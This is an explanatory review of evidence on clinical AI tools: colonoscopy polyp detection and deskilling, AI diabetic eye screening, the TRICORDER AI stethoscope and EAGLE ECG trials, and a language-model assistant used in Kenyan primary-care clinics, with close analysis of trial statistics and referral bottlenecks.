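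The two studies also measured different things. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, whether or not they were adenomas, and endoscopists judged the size by eye. If endoscopists became worse only at finding adenomas smaller than 5 mm, the decline would show up in the Polish figures but not the Norwegian ones.

Another difference is that the endoscopists in Poland still used AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. However, the Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided performance did not decline.

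### Lost skill or less effort

An endoscopist's ADR could fall because they have become worse at recognising polyps, or because they can still recognise them but don't look as hard. Someone used to the software checking the screen may search less actively even when it is off. An eye-tracking study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that people's eyes moved less across the screen when they used CADe, but it doesn't show whether the habit persists when the software is off.

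Reduced effort and lost skill need different remedies. A hospital could address reduced effort with reminders, feedback or a minimum inspection time, but an endoscopist who has lost the skill needs practice. A test with recorded colonoscopies could help distinguish the two. Endoscopists would look for polyps in similar videos before they started using AI and again some months later. Both times, they would work without AI and know that they were being tested.

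| Explanation for a lower ADR | Result on the recorded test | After AI is removed for good |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Worse than before AI | Stays low until they have practised |
| Less effort | About the same | Recovers quickly |
| Different patients | About the same | Changes only if the patients do |

Recording inspection times and eye movements during ordinary unaided colonoscopies would help distinguish between the last two explanations. If endoscopists were looking less carefully, both measures should change, but a different mix of patients wouldn't necessarily affect either.

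None of the three studies included such a test. Reduced effort fits the evidence somewhat better than lost skill, because the Polish decline appeared within months and the Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear decline after CADe was removed. But Pedersen and colleagues didn't measure unaided performance while CADe was in use, so it may never have declined in the first place. The change in patients could also explain much of the Polish result.

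### Endoscopists who train with AI

Trainees have no established skill to lose, so the concern is that they will never develop it, which is called never-skilling. Dominitz asks whether they will learn to look for the green boxes CADe draws instead of for polyps. An editorial on the VA study, which Calafiore describes, warns that trainees could come to depend on CADe, and that this would hide their weaknesses until they had to work without it.

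The most direct evidence so far is more encouraging. Orzeszko and colleagues followed six new endoscopists in Poland, three trained with CADe and three without, who had each done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, those trained with CADe had an average ADR of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others, and found sessile serrated lesions in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%. Orzeszko and colleagues think the CADe-trained endoscopists learned to inspect the bowel more thoroughly because they had to check so many boxes, including the false ones.

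The study covers 6,000 patients but compares only two groups of three new endoscopists. Trainees' ADRs vary widely, from 14% to 36% in one study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite. If the standard deviation between new endoscopists were five percentage points, two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by at least as much as these did about one time in five, even if CADe had no effect on training. The trainees also had various mentors, and nobody recorded their ADRs during training.

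The Norwegian study can't show what happens to someone who uses CADe from the first day, because even its less experienced endoscopists had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand.

Trainees may be more exposed to deskilling than their seniors because they seem to rely on the software more. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used CADe. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every box, while those in mid-career mostly relied on their own inspection and used CADe as a backup. Most of the late-career group found it distracting and stopped using it. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are.

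Barkun and colleagues therefore propose that early-career endoscopists practise both with and without CADe. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend that trainees have regular sessions with the AI off, formal skill assessments, and separate teaching on serrated polyps and early cancers. These precautions are reasonable, but there is no good evidence yet on how much unaided practice trainees need or when in training they should get it.

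### When a skill can be let go

Some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, another letter of the same title about the Polish study. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest, as happened with calculators. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps could concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall, including its blind spots, and on deciding which growths matter.

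Their conditions for this are that robust evidence shows the AI improves outcomes or efficiency, and that staff keep the skills they need for when it is unavailable, works badly or misleads them. They recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and track performance with and without it separately.

Colonoscopy only partly meets these conditions. CADe increases the number of adenomas found, but nobody has shown that it prevents cancer. There is also no good evidence that endoscopists use the attention it frees to expose more of the bowel. In the VA study, they found no more sessile serrated lesions with CADe than without it, so they still need to be able to find those themselves. They also have to reject false alarms, which takes much of the same skill as finding polyps unaided. An experienced endoscopist could perhaps safely lose a little of that skill,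 but a trainee has to acquire it first.

How much a decline matters also depends on how often endoscopists work without the AI. As a rough illustration, if the ADR rises by 4.2 percentage points when CADe is on, as it did at the VA's equipped facilities, and falls by 6.0 points when it is off, as in Poland, the overall ADR would still go up if CADe were on in more than about 59% of colonoscopies. The VA has since decided to buy devices for all of its roughly 155 endoscopy units, so most of its endoscopists could stay above that level. Any loss of skill would then mainly affect patients when a device fails or when an endoscopist moves to a hospital without one.

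## Referral from primary care: eye screening and an AI stethoscope

A general practitioner (GP) or clinic nurse who screens patients with AI usually has to refer them to somebody else, whereas an endoscopist who agrees with a CADe box can usually remove the polyp straight away. Patients benefit from the screening only once a specialist confirms the disease and treats it, so the tool's value depends on whether staff use it, whether patients go to the appointment and how many patients the specialist clinic can see.

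### When the next clinic is full

Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a disease. It flags 45 of the 50 sick patients and 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so 140 people need an appointment. If the clinic has room for only 100 of them and chooses them without regard to urgency, it sees about 32 of the sick patients. The effective sensitivity of the whole service is then about 64%, compared with 90% for the tool alone.

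| Sensitivity | Specificity | Sick patients referred | Healthy patients referred | Sick patients seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 95 | 32 |
| 98% | 90% | 49 | 95 | 34 |
| 90% | 95% | 45 | 48 | 45 |

Raising the sensitivity to 98% gets only two more sick patients seen, because the extra referrals compete for the same 100 places. Raising the specificity to 95% gets 13 more seen, because the clinic then has room for everyone the tool flags. The clinic could also see more than 32 sick patients by taking the patients with the highest predicted risks first, but only if the tool reports each patient's risk and not just a yes or no. Even the original tool gets far more sick patients seen than filling the clinic at random, which would get about five seen.

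### Diabetic eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, and early treatment can often stop it getting worse. Screening requires a photograph of the retina and a person or software to grade it. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to Fudzilla, and its health ministry aims to screen 60% of those patients each year.

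Before Google's model reached Thai clinics, researchers tested it on stored photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) used 25,326 gradable images from the national screening programme, but clinics also have to deal with photographs too poor to grade.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the model. The nurses had been judging the photographs themselves before sending them to an ophthalmologist, and their ability to do so varied. The model could give an answer during the visit, but it rejected photographs that were blurred or partly dark, and slow internet connections delayed uploads. A referral could also mean a long journey to a hospital, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part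 because they feared the journey would be unnecessary.

Rejected photographs can fill a clinic quickly, because the safe response is to refer the patient. Suppose that in the example above, 20% of the photographs are ungradable, regardless of whether the patient has the disease. The service would then refer 312 people instead of 140, including 46 of the 50 sick patients, one more than before. A clinic with 100 places would see only about 15 of those 46.

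A 20% share of ungradable images isn't extreme. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI eye screening. The share was 29% and 35% in two American services and 58% in another Thai service, where staff didn't use pupil-widening drops for the first three months.

A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed Google's model through Thailand's national screening programme. The model was 94.7% accurate at identifying retinopathy that threatened patients' sight. Staff referred 2,412 of the 7,651 patients (31.5%), for reasons that also included milder disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. A hospital therefore couldn't have predicted how many patients to expect from the accuracy figure alone. Retina specialists checked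 every photograph as a safety measure, so the study didn't show how much specialist time the model could save.

### Getting the result before going home

Two randomised trials have tested whether an immediate AI result makes patients more likely to get the eye care they need. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports on ACCESS, a trial in Baltimore of 164 people aged 8 to 21 who had diabetes and had not had an eye examination in the previous six months. Half had a 5-to-10-minute AI examination at their diabetes clinic and got a diagnosis without waiting for a doctor. The other half were referred to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, told why the examination mattered and given a handout on how to get one.

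Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group. The study's design largely explains the 100% rate, since the AI test itself counted as the examination and participants took it during the clinic visit. Testing during the visit was still a real gain, because it replaced a trip that most of the other group never made. But the test protects sight only if patients who need treatment then get it.

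The AI flagged 25 of the 81 patients in its group, and 16 of those 25 (64%) went on to see an eye specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the other group, but the 25 had just heard that they had signs of eye disease, while the 82 patients in the other group had only heard that they should have a check-up. The shares of all patients who saw a specialist were almost the same in the two groups: 16 of 81 (20%) and 18 of 82 (22%).

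So the AI mainly changed which patients went to a specialist. None of the 18 in the comparison group had diabetic eye disease. Measured against a retina specialist's review of the AI group's photographs, the model had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease and 15 were false alarms. If flagged patients with and without the disease were equally likely to attend, about six with the disease reached a specialist.

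The Rwandan trial, RAIDERS, comes closer to isolating the effect of speed. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, staff screened 827 patients and the model marked 275 for referral. The researchers randomised only those 275. Leigh and colleagues report that 136 got the AI's result immediately, while 139 got a result three to five days later, after a person had graded their photographs. In the immediate group, 51.5% attended the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the delayed group (odds ratio 1.62, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.61). That is one extra attendance for about every eight patients told immediately, although the interval only just excludes no effect.

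The model had flagged everyone in both groups, so better detection can't explain the difference. Leigh and colleagues explain it with a standard theory of behaviour, in which people act when they are able to, have the opportunity and feel motivated. A patient who is still at the clinic can ask what the result means and how to get to the hospital. A few days later, the worry that brought them in may have faded, or the clinic may be unable to reach them. But patients in the immediate group also received a colour-coded report, while the others got text messages and phone calls, so the form of the message may have mattered as well as its timing.

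A faster tool can get more patients with the disease to the hospital even if it detects fewer of them. Suppose human graders detect 90% of patients with the disease and a model detects 80%. At the attendance rates in Rwanda, 36% of all patients with the disease would reach the hospital after human grading and 41% after the model's immediate result.

A trained grader at the clinic could provide an immediate result without AI. In some places, a personal result may be enough to raise attendance. Joseph, Kim and colleagues (2019) ran a trial without AI among 801 patients in India, reported in *Effectiveness of Teleretinal Imaging–Based Hospital Referral Compared With Universal Referral*. Patients were more likely to attend the eye hospital if a doctor's office had screened them with retinal photographs than if it referred everyone with diabetes.

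Across the six studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening (95% confidence interval, 1.18 to 3.03). Only two of the studies, ACCESS and RAIDERS, were randomised, and several services added reminders, phone calls or advice alongside the AI. Attendance tended to rise most where the AI replaced a policy of referring everybody, and less where people already graded the photographs.

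Attendance is also an incomplete measure of success, because it includes patients with false alarms. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the protocol for a trial of 2,364 people, uses a better measure, the share of people who really have referable disease and attend the eye clinic. Its comparison group waits two to four weeks for a result by phone, so the trial should also show whether a longer delay reduces attendance more than the few days in Rwanda did.

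### A stethoscope in 96 GP practices

In the eye trials, research or clinic staff made sure that patients had the AI test. In the UK's TRICORDER trial of an AI stethoscope for detecting heart failure, GPs decided whether to use it. Heart failure means that the heart can't pump enough blood to meet the body's needs. Its early symptoms, such as tiredness and breathlessness, have many other causes. In the trial's protocol, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) estimate that 70–80% of new diagnoses come only after an emergency hospital admission, although most of those patients had already seen their GP.

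The stethoscope, made by the California company Eko Health, records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a simple electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. A phone app sends the recording to three algorithms, each of which returns only a yes or a no. One checks for a low ejection fraction, a sign of heart failure in which the heart's main chamber pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. The others check for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to strokes, and for heart valve disease. In earlier research, the heart-failure algorithm had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80%, according to Imperial College London's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics*.

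In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 practices. They gave the stethoscope to 96 practices with about 702,000 registered patients, and the other 109, with about 851,000 patients, worked as usual. Staff had one training session and could use the device whenever they thought it appropriate. Over the year, 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations.

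The stethoscope did not increase the number of heart failure diagnoses. By intention to treat, which compares all the practices as randomised, the rate of new diagnoses was 0.94 times the rate in the other practices (95% confidence interval, 0.86 to 1.02). The top of that interval allows for an increase of only 2%, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect one of 22%. Nor did the stethoscope shift diagnoses from hospital admissions to community clinics. (Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, gives the raw totals as 1,342 diagnoses with the stethoscope and 1,984 without it, but the second group had many more patients.)

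A GP who acts on a positive result still has to send the patient through the usual pathway, which starts with a blood test. The blood test determines how urgently the patient needs to see a specialist and have an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart). Only 10% of patients get through this pathway on time, according to Kelshiker and colleagues' protocol. Some patients whose positive result was correct may therefore still have been waiting for a diagnosis when the trial ended.

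### Why the device didn't multiply diagnoses by 2.33

The trial team also compared patients examined with the stethoscope to similar patients in the other practices. The examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure (95% confidence interval, 1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley notes that the BBC and the Guardian reported results like these in August 2025, after a conference talk. The trial had finished by then, and the main comparison appeared months later.

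The trial randomly assigned the stethoscope to practices, and GPs there chose which patients to examine with it. They would naturally use it more often on patients they suspected of having a heart problem, who are more likely to have heart failure whatever the device shows. Suppose the stethoscope has no effect. Among 1,000 patients, GPs suspect a heart problem in 200, of whom 10% have heart failure, compared with 1% of the other 800. If GPs examine 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, 5.5% of the examined patients have heart failure, compared with 2.3% of the rest. Examined patients are then 2.4 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure, purely because of how GPs chose them.

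The researchers matched each examined patient to a similar one, but the records often don't show what a GP suspected. A reader's comment on StatsChat quotes the paper as saying that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease. The comparison patients needed only to have had a face-to-face consultation, which could have been about a sore knee. The researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to their records.

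The trial's main result gives another reason to doubt the 2.33 figure. The 12,725 examinations covered at most 1.8% of the patients registered with the 96 practices. If those patients had five times the average risk of heart failure, they would normally account for about 9% of diagnoses. Multiplying their diagnoses by 2.33 would have raised the total by 12%, or by 6% if half of the extra diagnoses came too late to be counted. Both are well above the 2% increase that the main result allows. An effect of 1.28, at the bottom of the interval for examined patients, would have raised the total by about 2.5% at most, which is much harder to rule out. The stethoscope may therefore help when GPs use it, but probably by far less than the headlines suggested.

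*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a review of randomised trials, includes some better evidence that the device can work. In a trial of 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women in Nigeria, the odds of finding a weakly pumping heart were 2.12 times as high with an AI stethoscope (95% confidence interval, 1.05 to 4.27). But the trial provided both the stethoscope examination and the echocardiogram, which removed the two obstacles that GPs and patients faced in TRICORDER.

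### Why GPs stopped using it

By 12 months, 70% of the practices with the stethoscope had stopped using it or rarely used it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that nearly 40% had stopped completely. Five practices made 34% of all recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth.

Clinicians mostly blamed how the device fitted into their work. It wasn't connected to the electronic record, so they had to enter results by hand, and they sometimes struggled to get a clean signal. Each of them also needed the app on their own phone, paired with the practice's stethoscopes. Opening the app, repeating a poor recording and typing in the result can make a 15-second test take much longer. When asked what would most increase use, clinicians ranked a link to the record above financial incentives.

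These obstacles differ from the under-reliance in the diagnostic experiments, where clinicians saw the AI's advice but discounted it. A GP who doesn't use the stethoscope never sees its advice, so training GPs to weigh that advice more sensibly wouldn't help, but connecting the device to the patient record might.

Inconsistent use, which Medcalf's article from Imperial College London gives as the main reason for the trial's result, is only part of the explanation. The practices averaged about 133 examinations each, more than twice the 60 eligible patients a year that the protocol had assumed. Use varied widely between practices, but even without the five busiest, the other 91 averaged about 92. A stethoscope that GPs use on fewer than 2% of their patients can change the total only if those are the right patients and the device finds disease the GP would have missed.

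Its accuracy in practice may also have been lower than expected. The same reader, commenting on StatsChat, put the sensitivity in the trial at between 20% and 40% and the specificity above 90%, but couldn't tell how the researchers had established who really had each condition. If the sensitivity was that low, some GPs may have made omission errors by taking a negative result as a reason not to investigate further, though the trial doesn't show whether this happened.

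A separate study, described in Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, shows that an AI stethoscope can look promising before GPs use it. The device detected 92.3% of cases of significant valve disease, compared with 46.2% for an ordinary stethoscope. But only 13 patients had audible disease, trained study coordinators, not GPs, used the AI device, and several of the researchers had worked for its manufacturer.

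### What the false alarms led to

A blood test or scan showed that about two-thirds of the patients the stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it. According to *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds* (Galvin, 2025), the researchers acknowledge that this could cause unnecessary anxiety and tests, but point out that the device also finds disease that doctors might otherwise miss. They recommend using it only for patients with suspected heart problems, not in routine check-ups.

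If about 10% of patients have the condition, a test with 91% sensitivity and 80% specificity will give false results in two-thirds of its positives. If only 2% have it, which is the protocol's figure for adults in general, more than nine out of ten positives are false. Each false positive leads to a blood test and perhaps a place in the queue for an echocardiogram. Similarly, the extra small adenomas that CADe finds can bring patients back sooner for another colonoscopy.

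Plans to expand use of the stethoscope were under way before the main result appeared. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds* (2025) reported that practices in Wales, South London and Sussex were to receive it.

### AI-read electrocardiograms in the EAGLE trial

The American trial EAGLE had more success with a similar algorithm. The Mayo Clinic developed the algorithm to detect a low ejection fraction from an ordinary ECG, and had also licensed it to Eko for handheld devices. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) covers 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG as part of their normal care. The researchers randomised 120 primary care teams either to see the AI's results or to work as usual.

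In *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, the system put a report in the patient's record and, if the result was positive, emailed the clinician to suggest an echocardiogram. It sent more emails if the clinician neither ordered one nor gave a reason for declining. Clinicians didn't have to use a new device or decide whom to test.

| | Usual care | AI results shown |
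|---|---|---|
| All patients: had an echocardiogram | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| All patients: new diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| AI-positive patients: had an echocardiogram | 38.1% | 49.6% |
| AI-positive patients: new diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days | 14.5% | 19.5% |

For every 1,000 patients, showing clinicians the AI's results led to about five more diagnoses and 10 more echocardiograms. The overall difference in echocardiograms could be due to chance, so there is little sign that the AI added much to the echocardiography service's workload. Its main effect on scans was to direct them towards the 6% of patients with a positive result.

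The ECG trial's figures for AI-positive patients are much more trustworthy than TRICORDER's figures for examined patients. According to *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, the algorithm read the ECGs of everyone in the trial, but only one group's clinicians saw the results. The algorithm therefore identified AI-positive patients by the same rule in both groups, without any influence from doctors' suspicions. TRICORDER couldn't identify patients this way because the GPs in its comparison practices made no recordings for the algorithms to read.

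(The Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* gives the increase in diagnoses among AI-positive patients as 43%. That is the increase in the odds. The share of patients with a diagnosis rose by about 34%.)

Pillay attributes EAGLE's success to its place in the normal workflow and describes its uptake as near-complete. Nearly every clinician may have received the results, but only half of the AI-positive patients had an echocardiogram, even with the reminders. Of those who did, about 39% were diagnosed with low ejection fraction, almost the same proportion as under usual care. Scanning the other half would probably have found more cases, though perhaps at a lower rate, since clinicians may have had good reasons not to order some of the scans.

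The workflow is a plausible explanation for the difference between the trials, but not the only one. EAGLE used a full 12-lead ECG in patients who already had a reason to have one. It counted any ejection fraction of 50% or less, whereas TRICORDER counted recorded diagnoses of heart failure. EAGLE's clinicians also seem to have had easier access to scans, since almost one in five patients had an echocardiogram within 90 days. A better-connected stethoscope would still send British patients into a pathway that only 10% complete on time.

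The best response to a positive result can also depend on the setting. The review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* describes a later trial among hospital inpatients, in which the alerts led doctors to consult cardiologists more often. The scans they ordered detected more disease without an overall increase in scanning.

Neither EAGLE nor the inpatient trial was designed to measure whether patients lived longer or felt better. Earlier diagnosis could help because effective drugs exist for a low ejection fraction, but only if patients start taking them. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, a pooled analysis of randomised trials, found more diagnoses with AI. The trials followed patients for between 30 days and 18 months, and it is still unknown whether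 the extra diagnoses reduce hospital admissions or deaths.

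## A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

GPs in the TRICORDER trial had to choose to use the stethoscope, and many stopped doing so. AI Consult avoids this problem because it runs automatically during every visit. It belongs to Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised internship and works without a doctor in the room.

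In the first version of the assistant, released in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice from one of OpenAI's language models. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the assistant rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but that clinicians often skipped it when they felt sure of a case.

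Clinicians often asked the model for advice without acting on it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had clicked the button. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The reviewers saw a safety risk in 547 of the original notes, and the advice led clinicians to remove it, at least partly, in 118 cases (22%). Yet clinicians adopted 67 of the model's 115 harmful recommendations (58%). When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, the model had mostly failed to correct something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. Clinicians may have adopted harmful advice more often because they could follow this kind by doing nothing, while helpful advice usually requires a change.

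Penda introduced the automatic version in January 2025. Whenever the clinical officer finishes typing in a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes to the model GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing but doesn't have to act on. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard signs of a defect that a specialist later confirmed.

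### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first study of the automatic version, which covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know that the study involved AI, then looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and OpenAI paid for it, chose the reviewing physicians and took part in the analysis.

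| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, first month | Reduction with AI Consult, following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The change after the first month came with a campaign to get clinicians to act on the alerts. The software also ran for the comparison group with its output hidden, so Penda could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, which suggests that clinicians who could see the alerts were mostly not acting on them. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda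 had also made the software faster and fixed alerts that didn't reliably appear, so the campaign may not explain the whole drop.

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning, which would be the opposite of deskilling. But nobody tested the clinicians with the tool switched off, and they may partly have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. For example, leaving out the vital signs triggers a red alert.

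The reviewers applied a strict standard. The published figures imply that they found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and a diagnostic error in about 35%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that these high starting rates may have inflated the improvement. When two reviewers read the same notes, they agreed on whether there was an error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

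Patients' reports of how they felt differed much less. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Visits took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

### The randomised trial

A smaller trial that tested patients' outcomes more thoroughly began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis. However, OpenAI had given Penda computing credits, and two of the researchers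 hold stock options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure.

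Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the trial randomised officers, and the two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, the AI group had 1,088 patients and the comparison group had 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. In an invented example with two clinics, one has three times the failure rate of the other, perhaps because its patients are sicker.

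| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 36 of 1,000 failed (3.6%) | 81 of 3,000 failed (2.7%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 36 of 3,000 failed (1.2%) | 9 of 1,000 failed (0.9%) |
| Both clinics | 72 of 4,000 failed (1.8%) | 90 of 4,000 failed (2.25%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but total failures are higher with AI because three quarters of the AI group's patients attended the clinic with sicker patients. Calendar time could have distorted the comparison in the SCREEN sepsis trial in the same way. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model makes such agreement more likely by pulling each clinic's estimate towards the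 average.

The trial may also have understated the effect, because some of its officers had just used the tool for 11 weeks in the earlier study. Any of them who moved to the comparison group would have kept whatever they had learned.

### Which decisions improved

The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. If 60% of diagnoses were appropriate without the tool, for example, about 72% would be appropriate with it.

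Agweyu and colleagues also tracked several common conditions for which good care is easier to define, and there the improvement mostly disappears.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever: correct decision on antibiotics | 46% | 42% |
| Adults: new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Patients with that new diagnosis: started treatment | 23.5% | 17.4% |
| Young children assessed for malnutrition: diagnosed with it | 36% | 38% |
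| Patients identified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 54% | 50% |

Only the difference in diabetes risk was statistically significant, and it favoured the group without the tool. The researchers suggest that the tool helped officers recognise people who already had diabetes, who would then no longer count as "at risk". About 135 such patients would be needed to explain the difference. The trial recorded almost the same number of patients diagnosed with diabetes in each group (32 with the tool and 33 without), which doesn't support this explanation, though those counts may leave out older diagnoses. The difference could also be due to chance. The researchers made nine comparisons of this kind, and if the tool had no effect on any of them, at least one would look this significant about one time in five. Either way, the practical consequences were probably small, because officers tested only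 5–6% of the people they considered at risk.

Spending on antibiotics fell slightly, by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run. Officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often as officers without it, so they may have chosen cheaper ones.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (92%), neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The physicians then judged whether the officer's response to each alert was justified.

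| Officer's response | Alerts | Advice was safe | Advice was neutral or unsafe | Response was justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 | 180 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 532 | 41 | 86 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 206 | 26 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 918 | 82 | 284 |

The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 responses (71.6%) unjustified, and in 701 of those the officer had followed the advice only partly or not at all. Automation bias was therefore a minor problem compared with under-reliance. Officers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They fully followed 20% of the safe advice and 18% of the rest, and rejected outright 22% of the safe advice and 32% of the rest.

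The 71.6% figure may make officers look worse than they were. One alert can contain several suggestions, and an officer who accepts most of them is still counted as following it only partly, which the panel rarely accepted. The panel also worked from written records, which might not show that an officer skipped a test because the patient couldn't afford it or because an examination had already settled the question. Njeri told Michigan Public that the recommendations were rarely wrong but helped only about half the time, so some of the safe advice may not have been worth following.

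### Why patients' outcomes barely changed

Most of these patients were going to recover whatever the officer did. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people in primary care have illnesses that clear up by themselves. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, and 98% of the comparison group had no treatment failure, so even a perfect tool could have prevented treatment failure in only 20 of every 1,000 patients. Similarly, reviewers in the first study found treatment errors in more than half of visits, but only about one patient in 25 reported not feeling better.

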